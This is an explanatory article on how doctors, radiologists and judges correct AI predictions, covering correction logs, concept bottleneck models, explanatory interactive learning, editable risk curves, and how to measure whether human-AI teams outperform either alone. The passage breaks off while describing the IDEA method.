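# Expert corrections of AI predictions in law and medicine

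## What a correction loop is and how its value is measured

In a correction loop, an AI system makes a prediction about a case, shows an expert what the prediction is based on, accepts a change from the expert and computes a new prediction. Researchers have built such loops for doctors, lawyers and judges, who are accountable for their decisions and often know something about a case that the software was not given. The idea predates today's language models. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a demonstration program called EluciDebug, which sorted email into work and personal, listed the words behind each choice and let the user raise or lower a word's weight.

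Whether an expert's correction works depends on what it is meant to achieve. It can fix the case at hand without improving the model. Even when it does improve the model, the expert's final decisions can still be less accurate than the model's own.

### One case, from prediction to update

In an invented example, a 67-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. A program reads his chest X-ray and blood results and computes a 73% chance of pneumonia. It lists three findings beside the number: fever, a new shadow in the lower right lung and a raised white cell count. It also outlines the shadow on the image. The doctor opens an X-ray from two years earlier and sees the same mark in the same place. The shadow is an old scar. She changes "new shadow" from present to absent and types in her reason. The program then computes a second probability, called the re-prediction,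 of 27%. A CT scan that evening shows the scar and no pneumonia.

The program saves the first prediction, the doctor's change and her reason, the re-prediction, and the scan result as one entry in a correction log. The model itself has not changed, so it will make the same error on the next patient with an old scar. The doctor's correction reaches other people only if the manufacturer's engineers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. They may do this months later, using a few hundred such entries.

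*Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) describes two loops, a short-term one that improves the immediate response and a long-term one that adds validated explanations to the training data. It calls for version control of both the models and the explanations. Version control is needed because a complaint about last year's image-reading model may no longer apply to this year's.

In medicine the long-term loop can also involve a regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these programs as medical devices, and its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers models that their makers intend to modify after approval. The guidance applies whether software makes the changes automatically ("continuous learning") or people make them by hand. A manufacturer can submit a plan in advance to avoid filing a new application for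 every significant change. FDA recommends that the plan describe the modifications, explain how the company will develop and validate them, and assess their risks and benefits. These steps are meant to come between a doctor's click in an emergency department and a change to the product.

### How the program weighs evidence

The drop from 73% to 27% comes from a short sum. The invented program starts at −3, its baseline for a patient with none of the three findings. It adds 1 for fever, 2 for a new shadow and 1 for a raised white cell count, so this patient's total is 1. A logistic function turns a total s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 73% for s = 1. Without the shadow, the total is −1 and the probability is 27%. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, use a sum of this kind, with extra terms for pairs of factors, and note that the weights act on the log-odds and do not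 directly represent changes in probability. The odds are the chance of pneumonia divided by the chance of no pneumonia, and the log-odds are their logarithm. Adding a weight w multiplies the odds by e^w. In a worked example from *Binary Response Analysis Using Logistic Regression in Dentistry*, a family history of diabetes has a weight of 0.558, so it multiplies the odds of high blood sugar by about 1.75.

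In the pneumonia program, a new shadow multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, in every patient, but its effect on the probability varies. It raises the probability by 46 percentage points in the man with fever and a raised white cell count, and by 22 points, from 5% to 27%, in someone with neither. An expert who edits a weight therefore can't expect the percentage to change by the same amount in every patient.

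Teso and colleagues warn that the weights in such a sum show the importance of each finding only if the inputs are independent, which they seldom are in practice. Fever and a raised white cell count, for example, often occur together. Training can assign most of their shared effect to either one, so a doctor who deletes the finding with the smaller weight may be wrong to conclude that it matters less to the disease.

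### What an expert can correct

The doctor in the example corrected an intermediate finding, a conclusion that the program draws from the raw data before reaching its answer. She could instead have changed the answer to "no pneumonia" without changing the findings behind it. If the program had outlined the cable of a heart monitor, she could have marked that region as wrong evidence, as users do in a family of methods called explanatory interactive learning. If the patient had been taking steroids, which raise the white cell count without infection, she might have reduced the weight the program gave to that count.

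An expert can correct the answer, the evidence used, an intermediate finding, or a weight. They can make any of these corrections by clicking, drawing, dragging a slider, or writing in plain words. If the correction is written, the system still has to work out which of the four it refers to.

An answer correction is the quickest to give but carries the least information, because it doesn't show where the error arose. The other kinds do, if the expert locates the error correctly. Teso and colleagues distinguish faults in the concepts a model extracts from faults in the weights it puts on them. If the doctor using the pneumonia program had set the weight on "new shadow" to zero, the total would also have come to −1 and the re-prediction to 27%, so both corrections would have given this patient the same prediction. But a program that kept the zero would ignore every genuine shadow from then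 on, and the prediction for a later patient who really had all three findings would also drop from 73% to 27%.

How far a correction reaches matters as much as what it corrects. A local correction affects only the case where the expert made it. A global correction changes shared rules, weights or memory, so it also affects later cases. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) objects to purely local systems because they leave the decision logic unchanged and the mistakes recur. In the paper's own system, a change to a shared argument applies to every future case that meets the argument's conditions.

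But a global correction is not always better than a local one. The steroid correction is right only for patients on steroids, so it should either stay local or become global with that condition attached. Dix and colleagues ask who decides whether feedback holds only in its own setting, but they leave the question open.

### Overrides

Many systems offer none of this. The doctor sees 73%, disagrees, and sends the patient home. This is an override, a final decision that departs from the model's recommendation and leaves the model unchanged. Even a good override doesn't help the next patient unless somebody stores it, finds out what was true, and uses the result to update the model.

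Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study, according to a review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Singh and colleagues, who work at the health company Altitude, argue for using overrides as training data, whereas researchers have mostly treated such rates as a fault in the alerts. Their proposed record holds the patient's state, the recommendation, whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected it, the action taken, the clinician's identity, the organisational context and the later outcome. It does not include the clinician's reason, which they propose to infer from patterns across many overrides.

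The reason for an override matters because many overrides don't mean that the clinician thinks the model is wrong. A clinician may agree with the advice but have no time to act on it that day. In a hypothetical example from Singh and colleagues, 35 of 50 primary care doctors decline to start a recommended heart-failure drug because they lack confidence in prescribing it. A model that learned naively from those refusals would stop recommending a drug that the patients need. Singh and colleagues propose a framework that gives more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area, but no validation of it has been reported so far.

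### Three tests of a correction

A correction can be tested on the corrected case, on similar cases, and on cases that the model already had right. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a medical benchmark around these checks in *Beyond Memorization*. They took exam questions that a language model answered wrongly, edited the model to supply the missing fact, and measured its accuracy on those questions, on new clinical scenarios that call for the same fact, and on unrelated questions that it had answered correctly before the edit.

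A correction method can do well on new scenarios but poorly at preserving old correct answers, or the reverse, so reporting only one of these results can mislead. On one small open model and one question set, a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA raised accuracy on the new scenarios from zero to 33.7%, but the model kept only 52.9% of the answers it used to get right. GRACE, which stores edits in an added component and leaves the original model intact, preserved 93.0% of the old answers but reached only 7.0% accuracy on the new scenarios.

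The test on the corrected case must compare the AI's answer with the truth (here, the CT scan), because agreement with the expert is guaranteed whenever the expert has simply typed in the answer. The test on similar cases measures generalisation, the effect of a correction beyond the case corrected. It needs held-out cases, which the testers keep out of both correction and training. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), for instance, the corrections came from 299 questions and the test used 1,201 others. The result depends heavily on how similar the held-out cases are to the corrected ones. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) defines generalizability as giving the new answer to a semantically equivalent question, which is a much easier test than a new clinical scenario.

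The check on previously correct cases is the easiest to forget, because nobody complains about a correct answer until it becomes wrong. A strictly local correction doesn't need this check, because it can't change any other case.

All three call for caution when a study simulates its users. Teso and colleagues note that many studies do this, often because real user studies take so much effort. A simulated expert who always supplies the reference answer shows what a system can do with perfect corrections, but tired doctors also make imperfect ones.

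### Expert alone, model alone, both together

None of those tests evaluates the expert's final decision. Doing so requires three accuracy figures from the same cases: the expert's without help, the model's without help, and the expert's after seeing the model's output, which is called the combined accuracy. When the combined accuracy is higher than both others, researchers call the result complementarity, or synergy.

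Suppose an expert working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases and the model in 80, and that together they are right in 78. One way to arrive at those totals looks like this:

| Expert alone | Model alone | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 60 |
| right | wrong | right | 6 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 |
| wrong | right | right | 12 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 |

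After seeing the output, the expert repaired 12 errors and spoiled 4 correct answers, for a net gain of 8 cases. Cases that the expert got right both before and after count equally in the 70 and the 78, so they don't affect the gain. For any set of cases, the net gain over the unaided expert equals repairs minus spoiled answers, however accurate the model is.

The expert and model together still gave 2 fewer correct answers than the model alone, because the expert corrected 6 of the model's errors but overrode 8 of its correct outputs. A hospital that cared only about accuracy would do better to let the model decide, but a study that compared only aided with unaided experts would not show this.

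The 4 spoiled answers are cases of over-reliance, in which the expert accepts a wrong output on a case he or she would have got right unaided. The 8 rejected outputs are cases of under-reliance, in which the model is right and the expert prefers a wrong judgment. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call the second kind of error "detrimental self-reliance" and keep "under-reliance" for final decisions that depart from a judgment the expert and the model shared. They prove that if the final decision always follows the expert and the model when they agree, complementarity requires that repairs outnumber spoiled answers and that the model errors the expert stops outnumber the correct outputs the expert rejects. In the example the first condition holds, 12 to 4, and the second fails, 6 to 8.

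Doctors often do better with AI help but still don't outperform the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues analyzed seven clinical data sets in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI output and then decided again. The aided doctors beat the unaided ones in all seven sets but beat the AI alone in only three. In a set of 840 decisions on heart tracings, made with a simulated AI, doctors corrected 72 of their initial errors and changed 12 correct answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 59% to 66%. The AI alone scored 70%. Pooled studies show the same pattern, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarizes them by saying that synergy is not the default.

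Recording each expert's answer before and after they see the model's shows which individual answers were corrected and which were made wrong, but it forces experts to commit to a view first. Other researchers compare separate groups, one with AI assistance and one without. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which studies court rulings against parties who never responded, counts over-reliance as cases in which assisted reviewers followed wrong advice and unassisted reviewers got the answer right. This method avoids the forced first answer, but part of the gap between the groups may reflect who was in each one.

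In a correction loop, "model alone" has to mean the model's first prediction. The 27% in the pneumonia case already reflects the doctor's knowledge of the old X-ray, so scoring it as the model's unaided work would credit the model with her finding.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, doubt that complementarity should serve as a gold standard. Nobody can compute it until the correct answers are known, so it gives a doctor no guidance on her current patient. It is also relative to how well the expert and the model do alone, so an expert who is right in 40 cases of 100 and a model that is right in 45 achieve it by reaching 50 together. The yes-or-no definition also ignores the size of the gain and the time and other resources it takes. One extra correct diagnosis in a hundred counts as complementarity even if every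 X-ray now takes the doctor twice as long.

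## Marking wrong evidence and correcting intermediate findings

Suppose the pneumonia program keeps outlining heart-monitor cables. If hospitals attach monitors mostly to their sicker patients, relying on the cables will often produce the right answer, so a doctor who corrects only wrong answers may never stop the program from using the cables. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed explanatory interactive learning, a method that lets users correct the explanation as well as the answer.

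### Marking what the model should ignore

The loop starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples and a model trained on a few labelled ones. The program picks a case from the pool, usually one whose label would be informative, and shows the user a prediction with an explanation, such as a heat map over the image. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction and explanation are both right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is right for the wrong reasons, which is the situation the method was mainly designed for, the user marks the parts of the image that should not have counted. The program then retrains the model and picks another case.

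Teso and Kersting turn the user's marks into counterexamples for training. The program copies the X-ray, keeps the label "pneumonia" and fills the cable region with random pixels, or with the same region from another pneumonia X-ray. It can make several copies for each marked region, and it adds them all to the training set. The label stays the same while the cable region varies, so a model that depends on that region will fit the copies badly. The method works with any kind of model because it changes only the data.

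The other way is to penalise the model during training for being sensitive to the marked regions. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, adapted such a penalty from earlier work by Ross and colleagues. For one training image, the quantity that training tries to make small (the loss) is:

L = −Σₖ cₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼ · ∂/∂hⱼ Σₖ cₖ log ŷₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

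The first term penalises wrong answers. Here yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and cₖ adjusts for unequal class sizes. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

The middle term contains the user's correction. hⱼ is the activity at place j in the network's last image-processing layer, and the derivative measures how much the predicted log-probabilities would shift if that activity changed slightly. Aⱼ is 1 where the user has marked the place as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the user marks the cable but not the lung. If the derivative is 3 at the cable and 2 at the lung, the cable adds 9λ₁ to the loss and the lung adds nothing. A larger λ₁ gives the reasons more weight relative to the answers.

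Schramowski and colleagues first tried both methods on small pictures of clothing with a grey patch added to one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An uncorrected network scored 48% on the test. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised the score to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. The penalty also raised it to 85%.

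### A test on diseased leaves

For their main experiment, the team cut leaf discs from healthy sugar-beet plants and from plants infected with a fungal leaf disease. They laid the discs on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. A neural network separated healthy from infected discs with 99% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups. The heat maps showed that this suspiciously good result depended on the agar. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently, and the network relied on it for infected discs even when the leaf had visible spots.

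A plant biologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, so the researchers could simulate her corrections by taking an outline of the leaf in each image and penalising the network for using anything outside it. After retraining, the heat maps highlighted the leaf, often the disease spots, but accuracy dropped to 95%.

The test images had the same telltale agar as the training images, so that drop doesn't show that the correction failed. The researchers had no test set without the agar, so they made two versions of the test images, replacing the background of each image with an average value.

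| Test images | Balanced accuracy before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to the average background value | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average value of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With two classes, 50% is no better than guessing. The corrected network performed better wherever the agar no longer indicated the class. A hospital could easily miss such an improvement if it tested a corrected model only on its own old images.

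On ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, the penalty lowered accuracy from 89% to 87%, and no setting the team tried stopped the network from using the background. Both methods also assume that the heat map shows what the model uses, which Schramowski and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

Medical images are harder to mark than pictures of leaves on agar, which can all be marked with one rule. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023) rules out marking whole skin-lesion collections pixel by pixel as too expensive. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) describes a way to train on corrected heat maps, but its experiments simulated the dermatologists' feedback.

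In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (2025), real people marked chest X-rays from a tuberculosis collection. They gave input only when the program's two most likely diagnoses were less than 0.3 apart in probability. A medical student's input helped the model more than a non-expert's, but the test had only one of each. Both gave their input at prediction time, so these were local corrections.

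### Changing a finding on a knee X-ray

Marking a region as wrong evidence doesn't give the model the correct finding for that region. A concept bottleneck model lets the expert supply it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the prediction into two parts. The first part, g, takes the image x and predicts a list of named findings, or concepts. The second, f, computes the answer from those findings alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). An expert who changes a finding can therefore change the answer.

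They tested this on 36,369 knee X-ray observations from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. The model predicted ten findings: narrowing of the joint space on two sides of the knee, and bone spurs and hardened bone at four sites each. It used these findings to compute a severity grade from 0 to 3.

In a simplified, invented example, f adds 0.6 times the score for narrowing on the inner side of the knee to 0.4 times the score for each inner bone spur. For one patient, the model scores the narrowing 1, a spur on the thigh bone 2 and a spur on the shin bone 1. The sum is 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.8, which rounds to grade 2. The radiologist sees that the "spur" on the thigh bone is an image artefact and sets its score to 0. The sum falls to 1.0, and the model now predicts grade 1.

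Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing the model's findings with labels that radiologists had recorded earlier, starting with the finding whose replacement had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. Replacing two findings cut the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical distance from the true grade, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Even before any correction, the models that predicted findings first were no less accurate than an ordinary network that predicted the grade directly from the image. Their errors were between 0.418 and 0.435, against 0.441 for the ordinary network.

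Those labels sometimes contained more information than a radiologist could get from one X-ray. Radiologists had scored the spurs and hardened bone only in people with definite osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. A "correction" to a non-zero spur score therefore also revealed to the model that the patient was in the scored group.

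The benefit of a correction also depended on how the researchers had trained the two parts:

- **Independent training** teaches f on the true findings.
- **Sequential training** teaches f on the findings that g predicts, errors included.
- **Joint training** teaches both parts at once, with a setting λ for how much the findings matter relative to the grade.

The independent model had the lowest error when all ten findings were replaced, but slightly higher error than the other models when none were. Its second part was trained on true findings, so it worked best when it received them.

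When Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network they used for f with a single weighted sum, true findings helped less, and they could not explain why. In a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, true findings slightly increased the error, which they attributed to the model's findings being poorly aligned with the real ones.

### Why a true finding can make the answer worse

Poor alignment often takes the form of leakage, which Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, define as encoding extraneous information from the input in the values of the findings. Suppose a jointly trained model outputs 1.3 for a spur that a radiologist would score as 1. The extra 0.3 reflects something about the shape of the bone that none of the ten findings covers, and the second part of the model has learned to use it. When the radiologist changes the value to 1,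 the finding becomes more accurate, but the information about shape is lost and the grade may become less accurate.

Galliamov and colleagues cite 2021 work by Margeloiu and colleagues, who found that joint and sequential training tend to encode extra information of this kind and that independent training comes closest to the intended behaviour. To address the problem, Galliamov and colleagues add a training penalty on the mutual information between image and findings, which measures how much information the findings contain about the image. The penalty raised the accuracy of one jointly trained model from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on a collection of photographs of animals and objects. They did not test it on medical images.

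An accurate correction can make a prediction worse even without leakage. Suppose the invented knee model had also scored the narrowing as 1 when it was really 2. With every finding right, the sum would be 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6, which is grade 2. The model's first prediction of grade 2 was therefore correct, because its two errors nearly cancelled out. A radiologist who fixes only the spur brings the sum to 1.0, which makes the grade wrong.

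Some developers therefore train models so that corrections do less harm. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) show in *When Lower Harm Misleads* that this can backfire. They measure harm as the average amount by which corrections increase the model's prediction loss, and useful gain as the average amount by which they reduce it, over the same set of corrections. The loss after correction equals the loss before it, plus harm, minus gain. If a model ignored every correction, harm would be zero, but so would gain.

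Lai and colleagues used three collections of breast ultrasound images. For one collection, a radiologist and a sonographer had independently labelled features such as the margin of each lump, and a senior reader had settled their disagreements. One training method averaged the loss over the possible corrections of each image, and another concentrated on the worst correction. When both models started from the same uncorrected predictions, the worst-case method reduced the harm from corrections but reduced the useful gain by more in all 21 comparisons, so its corrected predictions were worse. The researchers replayed stored labels and did not test live use.

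A model can also have a low harm score because its initial predictions are poor and have less room to get worse. In a test on bird photographs, Lai and colleagues trained models with a penalty on harmful corrections, using 80 different sets of findings. The penalty reduced harm but increased the loss in all 80, almost entirely because the predictions were worse before anyone corrected them. A hospital comparing two correctable models should therefore check how accurate each is before and after correction, as well as how often corrections make predictions worse.

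### Reusing a correction on similar cases

In the original design, the program discards each correction after one use. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) introduces CB2M, which adds a memory that can apply corrections again. The memory has two linked parts. For each image that the model got wrong, one part stores an encoding (the list of numbers that the network computes just before it predicts the findings), and the other stores the expert's correction.

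When a new image arrives, the program measures the Euclidean distance between its encoding and each stored encoding. If the nearest stored mistake lies within a threshold t, the program applies that mistake's correction to the new image. Otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged. The developers choose the largest t at which reused corrections do not lower accuracy on the tuning data.

The researchers tested CB2M on bird species and on a task in which the model identifies a handwritten digit (the finding) and then classifies it as odd or even (the answer). In one version of the digit task the training data had very few 9s, and in another the digits had misleading colours. They used true labels to simulate all the corrections.

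| Task | Original model | With CB2M | With fine-tuning on the corrected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Odd or even, few 9s in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Odd or even, misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

Accuracy improved much more on the images where the memory was used, rising from 5.0% to 88.7% for birds. But the bird test was easy, because the new images were blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of the photographs on which the model had been corrected. The digit tests used held-out images.

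Fine-tuning beat the memory on two of the three tasks. Steinmann and colleagues argue that the memory still has practical advantages because it needs no retraining, and a user can inspect it and delete a correction that turns out to be wrong. It can also flag likely mistakes before anyone corrects them, by finding new images that resemble old errors.

These experiments do not show that a medical correction can be safely reused whenever two images are similar. The doctor in the pneumonia example recognised the scar because she had opened an X-ray from two years earlier. The encoding of the new X-ray contains no information from the old one. If another patient had a fresh shadow that looked the same, the memory could apply her correction and cause a real pneumonia to be missed.

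### Simulated experts and real ones

Most 2026 tests of expert corrections in medicine still use stored labels in place of a clinician. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing wrong findings with correct ones raised the AUC for diagnosing lung nodules by 0.139, but by only 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one.) The paper notes that replacing findings this way assumes somebody already knows which ones are wrong, and it calls for tests with radiologists.

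*NeRD* (2026) made a stronger assumption. Its simulated clinician corrected only skin-lesion cases in which the model got both the diagnosis and at least one finding wrong. Correcting these 73 cases, with an average of 2.26 corrections each, raised overall accuracy from 80.76% to 85.82%. A real clinician would not know in advance which diagnoses were wrong, and would sometimes change a finding in a case the model had diagnosed correctly.

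Real clinicians also enter wrong findings. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), correcting 18 skin findings with true labels raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points to 82.8%, and entering false values made the predictions worse. The paper takes this as evidence that the diagnosis depends on the findings. It also means that an expert's mistakes affect the diagnosis, just as correct findings do.

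In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), domain experts reviewed the model's findings on ultrasound images from an outside group of patients, and the effects of changing those findings. Fine-tuning the model after such changes gave it only a marginal advantage in AUC on a test set similar to its training data.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let clinicians adjust a model's findings in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model offered a second opinion and listed 22 findings, such as "plaque" and "scale". Each finding had a slider, and moving it immediately updated the model's prediction. The model was right on 70% of the photographs.

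Seven of the twelve participants moved sliders. They made 93 changes in about 32 of the 120 diagnoses, and 14 of those changes altered the model's answer. The researchers classified 48 of the 93 as attempts to correct an error and the other 45 as adjustments, in which the participant set an intermediate value or moved the same slider more than once, for example to see what the model would do. Recording all 93 as statements of fact about the patient would therefore be wrong in many cases.

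The sliders helped people understand the model, and users and the model agreed more often, but accuracy did not rise significantly. Furby and colleagues also had 104 lay people play blackjack with a model's advice, and found that showing the findings without sliders had a similar effect on accuracy. Interventions often increased trust in the model, sometimes without justification. Twelve clinicians are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but five of them never touched a slider, whereas a simulated expert corrects every finding it is asked about.

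Checking findings also takes effort, and few clinicians will check 22 for every patient. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) rank the findings separately for each case, so the user first sees those most likely to change the answer. On bird photographs, this method improved accuracy with fewer corrections than a ranking based on a simple weighted sum. They have not tried it with clinicians.

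### Checking the facts behind a cancer guideline

The same design works for text, where the findings are statements about a patient's records. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Color Health that works out which tests a newly diagnosed cancer patient still needs before treatment. A language model first reads the records and answers a list of questions taken from clinical guidelines, such as whether the patient has cancer in the lymph nodes. Each answer is "yes", "no" or "unknown", with an explanation and quotations from the records. A clinician can change any answer. Fixed logical rules then turn the answers into a list of recommended tests, which the clinician can also edit.

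The company tried the system on the records of 50 breast cancer and 50 colon cancer patients from the University of California, San Francisco. It ran each patient twice, once with the records up to diagnosis and once with those up to the start of treatment. One primary care physician, a Color employee, reviewed everything. The physician changed 260 of 12,532 answers (2.1%) and then 135 of 2,971 recommended tests.

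When the researchers sorted the changed answers, they found that the system had made real errors in 1.3% of all answers. Another 0.7% were artefacts of the study, such as placeholders left by removing personal data, and in 0.1% the physician was wrong. More than a third of the real errors involved dates. In one case the system answered that a 56-year-old was not younger than 65, which matters because the guideline offers genetic testing to breast cancer patients under 65. Once that answer is corrected, the rules can recompute the recommendation, and the developers can prevent the same error in later patients by using ordinary code for date arithmetic.

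Some disagreements could not be fixed this way. The system recommended a PET-CT scan for a patient with kidney failure and an enlarged heart because it classed both conditions as possible signs that the cancer had spread to other organs. The physician removed the scan because neither condition came from the cancer. Clinical judgments like this made up 39.2% of the valid changes to the recommended tests, and Al-Dajani and colleagues expect physicians to keep making them however well the system reads the records.

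The paper presents its results as clinical-level accuracy above 95%, but its 97.9% figure is the share of answers that one physician left unchanged. Nobody compared the answers with an independent set of correct ones, so an error that the physician overlooked counts as a success. The physician took a median of 5.2 minutes to approve the roughly 89 answers in a breast cancer run, or about three and a half seconds per answer. That is long enough to notice an odd answer but hardly long enough to check each one against the records.

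### Editing the reasons for a criminal sentence

*Towards Interactivity and Interpretability* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a two-step system for Chinese criminal cases. The system first generates two short rationales from the facts, one for the charge and one for the penalty. A judge can rewrite either rationale before the system predicts the law article, the charge and the length of the sentence.

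In one example, a man cheated a victim out of 166,000 yuan by promising to get the victim's relatives a lighter punishment. He later turned himself in and returned 100,000 yuan. The generated penalty rationale mentioned his confession but left out his surrender, and the system predicted 42 months in prison. After the surrender was added to the rationale, the system predicted 36 months, which was the actual sentence.

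To measure the effect over the whole test set, Wu and colleagues replaced every generated rationale with the one from the court's opinion. The micro-F1 score for predicting the charge, which here amounts to the percentage of correct charges, rose from 95.21 to 99.18. The share of predicted sentences within 25% of the real one rose from 33.15% to 48.95%. The score for the law article didn't change, because the system predicts the article from the facts alone.

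A working judge would probably see smaller gains than these. The court wrote its reasons to justify a verdict it had already reached, so they can come close to stating the charge. In the fraud case, the rationale includes the phrase "defrauded others' property". A judge who can write that has little need for a program to predict "fraud". The length of the defendant's sentence is less obvious from the reasons, and even with them as input, the system's prediction was off by more than 25% in just over half of the cases.

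## Editing weights that an expert can read

If the rationale omits a defendant's surrender, a judge can add it, but this corrects only that defendant's case and doesn't change the weight the system gives to surrender. An expert who thinks a program gives a fact too much or too little weight in every case has to change the weight itself. That is practical only if the model has few weights and each corresponds to something the expert can name.

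### Word weights and risk curves

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested such edits with EluciDebug, a program set up to sort messages into hockey and baseball. For each word, the program showed one bar for how strongly the word indicated hockey and another for how strongly it indicated baseball. When a user dragged the hockey bar upward, the program counted the word as if it had appeared in hockey messages more often than it had. It increased these imaginary occurrences as real messages came in, so the edit did not lose its effect.

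The classifier started with ten labelled messages, and 77 people had 30 minutes each to improve it. Forty could edit words as well as label messages, and 37 could only label. The word editors reached an average F1 score of 0.85 and the labellers 0.77. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false matches and missed ones.) Each action by a word editor produced roughly twice the gain of a labeller's, and the word editors scored 52% higher than the labellers on a test of how the classifier worked.

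But those scores came from classifiers that used only a short list of words. When Kulesza and colleagues recomputed them with every word in the labelled messages, the labellers scored 0.94 and the word editors 0.87. The labellers had labelled 182 messages on average, compared with 47 for the word editors.

Such edits can also fail on new text. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, had 25 machine-learning practitioners add and remove words and phrases that a classifier uses to judge whether a text is positive or negative. On average, the edits did not improve performance on held-out texts. Earlier research found a benefit when a classifier had at most 50 training documents, so word edits may help mainly when training data is scarce.

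A single weight can't capture the effect of a quantity such as age or temperature, which can rise and then fall. A generalised additive model gives each feature a curve instead. The program reads a score off every curve and adds the scores to get the log-odds. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that displays the curves and lets people flatten, smooth, drag or delete parts of them.

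Physicians on the team used it on a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia, trained on the records of 14,199 patients. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, perhaps because hospitals had treated them earlier and more intensively. A hospital that relied on the model for admissions might have sent patients with asthma home, so the team deleted the effect of asthma from the model. The predicted risk also dropped sharply after the age of 100, and the team raised it to match the risk for slightly younger patients. The age edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients in the sample, and the model now wrongly classed two of them as likely to die.

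Such figures cannot show whether an edit was right. The records reflect the care patients received, so if asthma patients died less often because of that care, deleting the effect will make the model less accurate on those records even if the edit was right. The same problem arose with the sugar-beet leaves. Wang and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients, although they planned to monitor an edited sepsis model in a large hospital.

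Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a loan model and rated its ease of use 6.14 out of 7 on average. The tool saves each edit with a time and a written explanation, and it can restore any earlier version. This covers much of what a correction log needs, but the tool doesn't record what turned out to be true.

The seven disagreed about what to edit. In the loan model, applicants with almost no debt scored lower than those with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debts often have little borrowing history. Two of the five raised the curve anyway, one of them to avoid penalizing people for having no debt.

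*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness in the pediatric intensive care unit* describes a way to avoid depending on one editor. Several clinicians rate the rules in a model that predicts whether a child can safely come off a ventilator, and the researchers compare the clinicians' ranking of the rules with the ranking in the data. Before refitting the weights, they divide each difference by the spread of the clinicians' ratings, so a difference counts for more when the clinicians agree with one another.

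### How IDEA turns a language model into a sum

EluciDebug and GAM Changer let people edit models fitted to data. IDEA, which He and colleagues published in April 2026, instead extracts a short, editable sum from a language model.

When prompted, the language model first describes 20 situations in which a particular outcome, such as loan approval, would occur. It condenses these into yes-or-no factors such as "stable employment". It then checks that each factor helps distinguish the outcomes and that together the factors cover everything relevant in the case description. It rewrites or drops factors that fail, adds missing ones, and repeats the check until the list passes.

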